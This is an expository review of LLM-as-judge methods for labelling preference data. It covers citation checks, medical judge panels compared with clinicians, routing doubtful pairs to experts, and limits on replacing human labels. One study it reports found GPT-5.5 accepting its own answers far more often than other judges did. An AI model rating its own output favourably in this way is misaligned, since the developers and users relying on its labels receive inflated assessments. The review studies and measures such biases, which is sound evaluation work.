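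On 12,249 pairs from SciArena, researchers and models both favoured answers that cited a wider variety of sources, but the models did so more strongly. When variety was one standard deviation higher, an answer's chance of winning was 1.8 percentage points higher among researchers and 5.2 to 7.5 points higher among the models. These are correlations, so something else about the answers could explain part of the difference.

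On 169 pairs from a second dataset, ResearchQA, the human judges penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point drop in the chance of winning. The models showed no comparable penalty, although they could have found these mismatches without opening the cited papers.

Hou and colleagues also altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer itself. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made all four models less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong past years reduced preference more than future years did, even though future years are impossible. Swapping the web links, so that titles led to the wrong papers, reduced preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was statistically significant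 for only two models.

A similar mistake in a legal answer would be to cite a real case for a rule that the case doesn't establish. The citation would look normal, and a judge could detect the problem only by remembering the case or reading it. Franzone and colleagues' judge can check an answer against the supplied passages, and LEXam's judges can compare it with a professor's answer. A panel with neither source passages nor a reference answer could unanimously prefer the answer that miscites the case.

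## Medical answers: panels of models against clinicians

Medical answers, like legal ones, can be fluent but wrong, and researchers have often compared model judges with medical experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which language models judged medical text or other medical material. In the 13 studies that reported how often judges and experts gave the same verdict, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Agreement depends heavily on the task.

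| What the judges assessed | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines | 96% |
| Adequacy and safety of lung cancer care | 90% |
| Facts in summaries of hospital stays | 89% |
| Mental health counselling | 73% |
| Links between medical terms and standard concepts | 66% |

A panel of four models produced the 96% result, and a panel of three produced the 90% result. Li and colleagues take such results as support for combining different judges. But both panels were given narrow questions and explicit marking criteria, which would help a single judge too. The reviewers knew of no large study comparing single judges, panels and debates on the same clinical task.

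The judges in the table assessed single items, so 83% agreement doesn't mean that 83% of preference labels, which compare two answers, would be correct. If a judge is right about each answer 83% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it is right about both answers in only 69% of pairs, though it will still pick the correct winner in some of the others.

### How combining expert opinions changes the result

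The review covers work by Chen, Wen and Zulkernine on medical summaries, in which one judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items and the majority of experts on 51%.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Three experts and a judge each decide whether 12 summaries are acceptable.

| The judge's verdict | Summaries | Matches at least one expert | Matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
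| Same as two or three experts | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Same as one expert | 4 | Yes | No |
| Same as no expert | 2 | No | No |

The judge matches at least one expert on 10 of the 12 summaries (83%) but matches the majority on only 6 (50%). When experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them. For example, if three experts were unanimous on 60% of items, a judge that tossed a coin would match at least one of them 70% of the time.

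For preference labels, the experts' majority choice is a more useful reference than the "at least one expert" rule. With only two possible labels, that rule accepts either one whenever the experts disagree. The majority can still be wrong, and scoring against it, like the alternative annotator test, gives no credit to a lone expert who notices a danger the others missed.

### Four judges that were too lenient

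In a study of incomplete medical questions, every judge on a panel of models was biased in the same direction. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all 50, and the same four models then judged the 200 answers.

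An acceptable answer had to acknowledge the missing information, express suitable uncertainty or ask a clarifying question. In one conversation, a user who had given birth six weeks earlier asked for a three-month plan for mild depression. GPT-5.5 wrote a full plan without saying that information might be missing. The models answered 92% to 96% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, so they didn't lack medical knowledge in general.

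Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the 200 answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judges had decided. The stricter clinician accepted 26 answers, the other clinician 35 and Afrasyab 27. In the table, a lenient error is an answer that the judge accepted but the human reference rejected. A strict error is the reverse.

| Judge | Answers accepted | Lenient / strict errors against the stricter clinician | Lenient / strict errors against the majority of the three |
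|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42 | 17 / 1 | 16 / 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 16 / 2 | 16 / 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 12 / 2 | 12 / 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33 | 9 / 2 | 10 / 4 |

The judges came from four companies, but all made mostly lenient errors. Flaws in the deletion method don't seem to explain this leniency. Although the method often cut messages in the middle of a word and left some questions answerable, the gap between the judges' average acceptance rate and the human majority's grew from 21 to 29 percentage points on the 28 answers where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information was missing.

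How lenient the judges look depends on which clinician they are compared with. Against the more lenient clinician, GPT-5.5 made nine lenient errors and two strict ones, Gemini made eight lenient and seven strict, and Grok made five lenient and seven strict. The two clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 answers. Requiring approval from both would pass 24 answers, while requiring it from only one would pass 37, more than Gemini or Grok accepted.

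Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may have applied different but defensible policies, such as asking questions before giving any advice, or giving conditional advice while making the uncertainty clear. A developer has to choose between these policies before collecting labels, because otherwise the majority vote depends on which clinicians are in the group.

### What voting corrected and what it missed

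The panel corrected GPT-5.5's bias towards its own answers. GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges accepted 70% of them on average. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it ranked second of the four models at handling missing information. When the full panel judged, it ranked third, and it stayed third whichever one judge Afrasyab removed.

Voting could not correct the leniency the judges shared. The next table groups the 50 answers by the number of judges that accepted them.

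| Judges that accepted the answer | Answers | Accepted by the stricter clinician | Accepted by the other clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Three | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Four | 31 | 23 | 26 |

The stricter clinician rejected eight of the 31 answers that all four judges accepted. Those eight are a third of the 24 answers that this clinician rejected. Majority and weighted votes both accept all eight, because no judge rejected them. Adding a fifth judge would help only if it rejected answers that the other four accepted and the voting rule let its vote change the result.

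A stricter voting rule removed other errors. When two of four votes were enough to accept an answer, the panel made 16 lenient errors and one strict error, judged against the stricter clinician. Requiring all four votes cut the lenient errors to eight and raised the strict ones to three. The total of 11 errors matched Grok alone and was slightly below the 13 disagreements between the clinicians. With 50 answers and eight methods, the best result may be partly due to luck, but it suggests that the voting rule can matter as much as the number of judges.

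### What lenient labels would teach a model

Afrasyab's judges accepted or rejected single answers, so the study doesn't directly measure the quality of preference labels. A judge that is equally lenient towards both answers in a pair still picks the same winner, but leniency makes the labels worse when it leads the judge to overlook the difference between a careful answer and an overconfident one.

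The vote counts give a rough idea of how often that would happen. Suppose a developer paired each of the 26 answers the stricter clinician accepted with each of the 24 they rejected, and preferred the answer with more votes. The panel would choose the accepted answer in 63% of pairs and the rejected answer in 6%. The other 31% would be ties, nearly always because all four judges had accepted both answers. Most of these pairs would combine answers to different questions, so real preference pairs could give different results.

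In the tied pairs, the label has to depend on something other than caution. Suppose a user who takes warfarin asks about ibuprofen for a sore knee, but the half of the message that mentions warfarin is missing. One answer is a question about what other medicines they take. The other is that ibuprofen is fine with food and that they should see a doctor if the pain continues. If every judge treats the advice to see a doctor as enough caution, both answers pass, and the judges may prefer the direct answer because it seems more helpful.

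A reward model trained on many such labels would learn to score direct answers above clarifying questions. The main model would then learn to ask fewer questions, even when the right answer depends on the user's reply. Collecting more labels from the same panel would reinforce this tendency.

### A panel that matched clinicians better than other clinicians did

The best evidence for medical panels comes from a hospital in Johannesburg. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had ten models diagnose real patients from their notes, laboratory results and scans. For 300 cases, two specialists reviewed the full record and agreed on a diagnosis, then scored one model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on accuracy, list of alternative diagnoses, reasoning and safety for the patient.

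Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each scored the same output, and the panel's score was the average of their scores. To compare the panel with people, Bassett and colleagues had a second group of specialists rescore 30 of the 300 diagnoses. Both the models and the second group received the first specialists' diagnosis as an answer key, and neither saw the patient's record. The table shows how closely each agreed with the first specialists.

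| Quality | Rank correlation: models | Rank correlation: second human panel | Weighted kappa: models | Weighted kappa: second human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The models did better in all eight comparisons and were less likely to make severe scoring errors. Their lead was much larger on rank correlation than on kappa. One likely reason is that their scores averaged about a point lower than the specialists', and a constant gap lowers kappa but doesn't affect rank correlation.

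The human results are much less certain than the models' because they rest on 30 cases instead of 300. Given the margins of error for diagnosis, the second human panel's correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66, and the models' from about 0.61 to 0.74. The models' lead is probably real, but it could be small. Comparing both groups on the same 30 cases would have ruled out the possibility that those cases were unusually hard to score.

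This is good evidence that models can take over the marking when a developer already has a specialist's diagnosis for each case. It doesn't show that they could judge the diagnoses without one. A developer labelling new questions would still have to find existing diagnoses or pay for expert panels, which cost Bassett and colleagues about $40 per case. The result also doesn't show that the marking needs three models, since each of them ranked the ten diagnosing models in nearly the same order.

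The specialists scored only one model's diagnosis for each case, so their scores can't show whether the panel would choose the better of two diagnoses for the same patient. Part of the correlation may come from the panel telling easy cases from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two diagnoses of the same case. The panel's strictness is less of a problem when it is choosing between answers.

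Specialists can also be wrong. Bassett and colleagues picked the 20 cases in which the models and the first specialists disagreed most, and asked their most senior clinicians to decide the diagnoses. Nine of the ten models scored higher on average against those diagnoses than the first specialists did, although the lead was clear for only two. The comparison may have favoured the models, because these cases were the most likely to contain a specialist's mistake and the senior clinicians had seen the models' diagnoses. Even so, it suggests that a model isn't always at fault when it disagrees with an expert label.

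### Five judges and eleven criteria

Panels helped much less when the judges had to assess many qualities of an answer. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) compared how five models and six clinicians rated answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient and GPT-5 too harsh. Panels built to balance these biases improved agreement on only one more criterion.

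Averaging a harsh judge with a lenient one can bring the average score closer to the clinicians' without making either judge better at recognising which answers are good. Suppose clinicians score one answer 4 and another 2, while a harsh judge scores both 2 and a lenient judge scores both 4. The judges' scores average 3 for each answer, which matches the clinicians' overall average but gives no way to tell which answer is better.

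The judges scored answers one at a time, so the finding that they matched clinicians on only four criteria could understate how well they would choose between the answers in a preference pair. To test this, a developer would need to compare how the judges and clinicians rank answers to the same question.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were also two of the three judges in Johannesburg, where the panel was too strict. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's leniency on one medical task and apply the same correction to another. The preprint of *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that its judges did substantially worse, and were less cost-effective, on Kinyarwanda text than on English text.

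Clinicians are a costly and imperfect alternative. In a related Rwandan study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, senior doctors earned about $9.17 for each answer they evaluated. At that rate, scoring both answers in a preference pair would cost about $18. The preprint also describes expert clinicians' ratings as highly inconsistent, which limits how closely any judge could match them.

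### Qualities that judges assess well

LLM judges tend to agree with clinicians when they have explicit criteria and something to check the answer against. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a single judge sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories, using the same written framework as the physicians. It agreed with them on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.85. If these categories were used to label preferences, two answers in the same category would tie, even if a physician would clearly prefer one of them.

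Results are less reliable when the criterion is open to interpretation. In Li and colleagues' review, GPT-4o's scores for the safety of counselling replies had a correlation of only 0.48 with experts' scores. But another judge reached 0.94 on one part of a detailed scale for psychological safety, so how precisely the criterion is defined may matter more than whether the subject is emotional or technical.

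Judges can also miss errors in well-written text. In one study from the review, they were poor at detecting invented facts and repetition in medical summaries, and some of their scores matched the experts' less closely than an older automatic measure of text similarity did. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human annotators when checking medical concepts fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. A judge that performs well on ordinary material may therefore do badly on the mistakes that are most important to catch.

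Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, respond to such results by checking a judge against physicians separately on each criterion. They argue that good agreement on factual accuracy doesn't show that a judge can assess treatment or safety. Their scoring rules also prevent good writing from offsetting an invented fact. A report that invents an important test result scores zero out of three for factual accuracy, and a diagnosis or treatment plan that relies on that result scores at most one.

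For preference pairs, an ordered list of qualities like the one Franzone and colleagues used for legal answers could do the same job if it put safety and accuracy ahead of clarity and the judges detected the danger. Such a list still needs testing on pairs that clinicians have labelled. Dietitians agreed with model judges on the better of two answers in their own field 68% of the time, and clinical psychologists did so 64% of the time.

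## Sending only the doubtful pairs to experts

Judges that agree with specialists on only two-thirds of pairs can't replace them, but they might still save specialists some time. If a system can predict which machine labels are likely to be wrong, a developer can keep the others and pay experts only for the doubtful pairs. In an early version of this approach, *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with different mixes of human and machine labels, then used the predictions to decide which pairs should go to people. Skywork's pipeline similarly used its reward model's mistakes to choose the next pairs to label. Most other methods decide one pair at a time, using an estimate of each label's reliability.

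### Setting a confidence threshold

The obvious ways to find doubtful labels are to ask the judge how confident it is, or to use the probability it gives to its chosen answer. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that both measures greatly overestimate how often the judge agrees with people. On pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its actual agreement rate by about 22 percentage points on average.

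Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, works as follows:

1. Take five people who have labelled earlier pairs, and collect five labels from each.
2. Run the judge five times on the new pair, each time with a different person's labels as examples.
3. Average the probabilities from the five runs. The answer with the higher average wins, and that average is the judge's confidence.

If the five runs give Answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the label is A and the confidence is 0.7.

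This method reduced the average gap from 22 points to just under 10. Most of the improvement seems to come from averaging several runs with different prompts. Imitating real people probably contributes little, because the gap still fell to 11 points when the researchers gave the examples random labels.

The developer then needs a confidence threshold above which to accept the judge's label. Jung and colleagues set it with about 500 human-labelled pairs. They start with a high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it. They use that count to calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for luck in the sample. They keep lowering the threshold until the upper limit exceeds the rate the developer will tolerate.

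Suppose the developer wants 90% agreement, which allows 10% disagreement, and 200 of the 500 pairs are above a certain threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them (6%), the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 8.8%, and the threshold can go lower. If it disagrees on 16 (8%), the upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold has to stay higher even though the observed rate is within the target.

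This caution makes a large difference. In Jung and colleagues' tests on summaries from the TL;DR dataset, their full system, which uses the upper limit, reached 90% agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4-turbo with a threshold set from the observed rate alone did so in only 47.5%.

The paper's full system has three judges: the cheap Mistral-7B, then the stronger GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. A pair moves to the next judge when the current one isn't confident enough. If GPT-4-turbo isn't confident enough either, the system leaves the pair unlabelled, but a developer could send it to a person instead.

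With a target of 90% agreement, the system labelled 55.7% of the summary pairs. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, it labelled 63.2%. For 10,000 pairs like the summaries, people would label about 4,430, plus the 500 needed to set the thresholds. This would roughly halve the human work and save about $71,000 at the earlier estimate of $14 for one professional's opinion. Up to a tenth of the 5,570 machine labels could still differ from the human ones.

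### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to average agreement across all the pairs the system labels, so the system can meet it while failing on a particular kind of pair. If 1% of those pairs are about drug interactions and the judges get every one wrong, those errors account for only one of the ten percentage points of disagreement that a 90% guarantee allows.

The guarantee also assumes that the pairs used to set the threshold are a random sample of the material being labelled. Jung and colleagues tested a departure from this by setting thresholds on answers from some models and then judging answers from others. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. Moving from general chat to medicine would be a much bigger change, and a developer would probably need new human labels for it.

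People also tend to disagree more about the pairs the system leaves for them. Each Chatbot Arena pair received three to five human opinions. On average, 90% of people chose the majority answer for pairs the system had labelled, compared with 82% for pairs it hadn't. If specialists are evenly split on a pair, one more opinion costs another $14 and does little to settle which answer is better.

### Doubt that an expert label can remove

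Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, proposes a way to avoid paying for those opinions. A judge can be uncertain because experts disagree with one another, which more labels won't change, or because it doesn't know what experts think, which more labels will fix. The usual measure of uncertainty, entropy, is highest when the predicted opinions are evenly split, and it is the sum of these two kinds of doubt:

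total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + doubt that labels can remove

To separate them, Lail has the judge predict how a group of experts would divide, then treats the prediction as a small number of real labels. A regression on the labels already collected sets this number, called the judge's "trust" for the item, from clues such as how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded and how closely the item resembles ones people have labelled. The method then adds any real labels for the item to the count.

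Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two pairs, and each prediction counts as five labels. No expert has labelled the first pair. Ten experts have labelled the second, and five chose each answer. The uncertainties are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| | No expert labels | Ten expert labels, split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Combined count for A and B | 2.5 and 2.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
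| Total uncertainty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Doubt that labels can remove | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The two pairs are equally doubtful by entropy, but a new label is worth much more on the first. One more vote for A would raise A's estimated support from 50% to 58% on the first pair, but only to 53% on the second.

### Tests on dice and crowd labels

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, each with its own bias. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to very detailed. Up to ten simulated rolls of each die served as labels. A nearly fair die gives mixed results however many times someone rolls it, just as a divisive question gets mixed opinions from experts. Lail knew every die's true bias, and so could check both kinds of doubt against exact answers.

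The method separated removable doubt from disagreement. Its estimate of removable doubt had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true amount of disagreement. Its estimate of disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with error. But total uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.57 with error, so the dice results don't show that separating the two leads to much better choices about what to label.

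The judge's stated confidence was misleading. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information, and 15 when the description was so detailed that the predictions were almost perfect.

The second test used real human disagreement on 3,113 inference questions from ChaosNLI, the collection of crowd labels that Kohli also used. Each question started with zero to ten labels, and each selection rule chose a tenth of the questions to receive more. Lail measured error by adding the gaps between the estimated and actual shares of people choosing each label. If the estimate is 60%, 30% and 10%, and people split 50%, 30% and 20%, the error is 0.2. The table shows the total error that the new labels removed.

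| Which questions get more labels | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most removable doubt | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest estimated value of one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing questions by removable doubt removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, which did no better than choosing at random. Choosing the questions with the fewest labels did almost as well as choosing by removable doubt, because the judge was about equally reliable on all the questions. Each of its predictions therefore counted as roughly five labels, and the questions differed mainly in how many labels they already had.

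The 83% figure also comes from an exploratory comparison. Lail's main planned test compared the estimated value of one more label with total uncertainty. It found an advantage of 4.5 units, but the result was inconclusive because the 95% interval ran from −2.2 to +9.4.

Lail reports how much error a fixed number of labels removed, not how many labels the method saved. If every chosen question reduced error equally, choosing by removable doubt would need about 45% fewer labels to match the 8.2-unit reduction from choosing by total uncertainty. This estimate is doubtful because the method had no clear advantage with a smaller budget.

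A developer starting a new preference dataset may gain even less. No pair has expert labels at the start, so counting them can't help. If the judge is also equally reliable on every pair, removable doubt and total uncertainty rank the pairs in nearly the same order. The method is more promising for a dataset that mixes everyday chat with rare drug interactions, where the judge's reliability should vary a lot. Lail's simulations show large gains in such conditions, but they mostly assume that the method's own model of the judge is correct. According to Lail, no public dataset has both this variation and enough human labels to test the method.

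### When another judge isn't worth asking

Before paying an expert, a developer could ask another judge. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a labelled sample to decide when to stop doing so:

1. Run every candidate judge on the sample.
2. On one part of the sample, record how often each combination of the current panel's verdicts goes with each correct label.
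3. On another part, measure how much each remaining judge would improve predictions based on those records.
4. Add the judge that helps most if it reduces the average squared error by more than 0.005. Otherwise, stop.
5. Repeat the search for each type of item, so that the system calls some judges only for the types where they help.

They tested the rule with seven judges. Six were small open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the seventh was the larger DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table shows accuracy on three sets of preference pairs.

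| Pairs | Best single judge | All seven judges | Stopping rule | Judges called per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| RewardBench | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 1.8 |
| Arena100K | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |

The rule helped most on LLMBar because that benchmark includes several kinds of pair designed to mislead judges, and different judges were useful for different kinds. Even there, the rule called more judges than necessary. When Zhu and colleagues raised the required improvement from 0.005 to 0.020, the average number of judges fell to two and accuracy rose to 74.4%.

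Stopping early is a drawback when the probabilities matter as well as the labels. On RewardBench, a learned formula that used all seven judges had a squared error of 0.020, compared with 0.029 for the stopping rule. However, the rule protects against redundant judges. When the researchers added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar panel, the rule did not use them, but they raised the squared error of a reliability-weighted vote from 0.206 to 0.286.

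Building the LLMBar panel took about 420 labelled pairs. With half as many pairs, accuracy stayed about the same, but the rule selected a largely different set of judges. A developer therefore can't conclude much from which judges are selected.

The rule can stop on a wrong label. On Arena100K, it stopped after one judge, which agreed with people on only 63% of pairs, because the other six would have added almost no information. The developer still has to decide which of those labels a person should check.

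### When to call a person

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for making this decision at the online furniture retailer Wayfair. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, check whether a photograph can be a product's main image. A small separate model predicts how likely each version is to be right. The system sends the image to a person if both versions will probably fail, or if neither is likely enough to be right.

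The system sent 21.7% of 1,405 test images to people. Its overall accuracy was 82.8%, assuming that people labelled all of their images correctly. About 78% of the machine labels on the other images were therefore right, compared with 68% to 69% when either version labelled everything. A simpler rule based on the models' stated confidence did nearly as well, sending 20.0% of images to people and reaching 82.0% accuracy.

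Both versions failed on 20.9% of the images. A system that sent exactly those images to humans, and always picked the right version for the rest, would have made no errors and needed slightly less human work than the actual system did. The actual system left 17% of all labels wrong, even after training on 6,550 labelled images.

The share of work that goes back to people varies widely. In *MAFA*, Hegazy, Rodrigues and Naeem describe a system at JPMorgan Chase that accepts 85% of its labels outright, accepts another 10% but marks them for occasional checks, and sends 5% to people. But they assume that people review 30% when they estimate the hours saved. These labels record what a customer is asking about, not which of two answers is better, so neither figure is a good guide to how much preference data people would need to review.

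Preference pairs also make it harder to predict when every judge will fail. If one answer is better and two judges disagree, one of them must be right. Both fail only when they agree on the worse answer, and a system that sends experts only the pairs judges disagree on will never send that one.

### The cost of escalating every disagreement

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 inference questions, and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). On the other 681, the panel's label was right 63.1% of the time. If the developer sent all 681 to a perfect human labeller, the 29 wrong labels would remain, and the panel would have reduced the human work by less than a third.

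Kohli also reports the panel's accuracy for each vote split, so other cut-offs can be compared. The last column shows how many additional human labels are needed to correct each additional mistake, compared with the row above.

| Machine labels accepted | Questions for people | Wrong labels left | Extra human labels per mistake corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 280 | |
| At least seven judges agree | 344 | 123 | 2.2 |
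| At least eight agree | 503 | 67 | 2.8 |
| All nine agree | 681 | 29 | 4.7 |
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 11.0 |

If each human label costs $14, the first 344 are the best value, at about $31 per corrected mistake. Correcting the last 29 mistakes by labelling every unanimous question would cost about $154 per mistake. A developer might reasonably stop after the first 344 labels for general chat, but $154 is cheap for drug interactions if the alternative is to train a model on dangerous advice.

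These figures assume that the human labeller never makes a mistake. An expert who got 5% of the 681 questions wrong would add 34 wrong labels, more than the unanimous questions contain.

Typical preference pairs would probably produce fewer split votes, because Kohli deliberately included many questions that people disagree about. Experts would then have fewer pairs to label, but a larger share of the judges' mistakes could be on pairs where they are unanimous, like the lenient verdicts that all four of Afrasyab's medical judges shared.

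### Why unanimous items need a random check

If experts label only the disputed pairs, the developer can't tell how many of the unanimous labels are wrong. The expert labels on disputed pairs can't provide an estimate, because the developer chose those pairs for being difficult. The developer can get one by having experts also label a random sample of the unanimous pairs, without seeing the panel's verdict.

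A sample of 100 would cost $1,400 at the earlier estimate. If the experts found nine mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between 5% and 16%. If they found none, it would probably be below about 3%. The precision depends almost entirely on the sample size, so 100 labels are about as informative for a million pairs as for 10,000.

A general sample can miss a rare but serious problem, as LEXam's 50 graded answers could, so the developer should draw a separate random sample from each high-risk subject. Checking a sample corrects only the pairs in it, so if a subject's error rate is too high, the developer has to send all of that subject's pairs to experts or give the judges something to consult, such as a drug reference.

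### The factor-of-two limit

A developer also needs human labels to measure how good the trained model is, and judges can reduce that need only so far. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied the problem of estimating a model's score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly or the share of comparisons it wins. A biased judge will get this score wrong however many answers it grades. The developer can correct the bias by having people grade a small sample too:

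corrected score = judge's score on the large set + (human score − judge's score on the small sample)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 100,000 answers. On another 200, it passes 82%, while experts pass 75% of the same answers. The judge's pass rate is 7 points higher than the experts', so the corrected score is 80% − 7 points = 73%. Nearly all the uncertainty in that score comes from the 200 expert-graded answers.

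Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the required number of reference labels by more than half. If a developer would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge, at least 500 are still necessary with one. The proof depends on these conditions:

- The judge and the reference labels both mark each answer as pass or fail.
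- The answers with reference labels are a random sample.
- The corrected score must be right on average, with no remaining bias.
- The judge agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's own answers pass.

The saving depends on the correlation between the judge's marks and the reference labels. The judge can make each reference label worth at most 1 / (1 − correlation²) labels. Under these conditions, the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5, so each reference label can be worth at most two.

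High agreement with experts does not remove the limit. If a model is right on 95% of questions, a judge that passes every answer will agree with the experts 95% of the time without identifying any of the wrong ones. In tests on MT-Bench comparisons, an expert label supplemented by GPT-4's judgements was worth less than two expert labels alone for all six models.

A better judge can save more labels. With the correction above, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could at best reduce the required labels to a quarter. Judging can also be much easier than answering, for example when the judge can run a program to check that it works. Dorner and colleagues note that sampling different types of question separately may also help, though in their tests it rarely more than doubled the value of a label.

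The result concerns an unbiased estimate of a single score, so it matters when the developer tests the finished model, especially if that model is now better than the judge. It doesn't directly limit how many training labels machines can provide, because a reward model can learn from labels that are biased or sometimes wrong. People probably checked less than 1% of Skywork's training pairs.

The panel that labelled the unanimous pairs can't reduce the number of expert labels needed to check a random sample of them. Its judges agreed with each other on every pair in the sample, so their votes can't help distinguish wrong labels from right ones.
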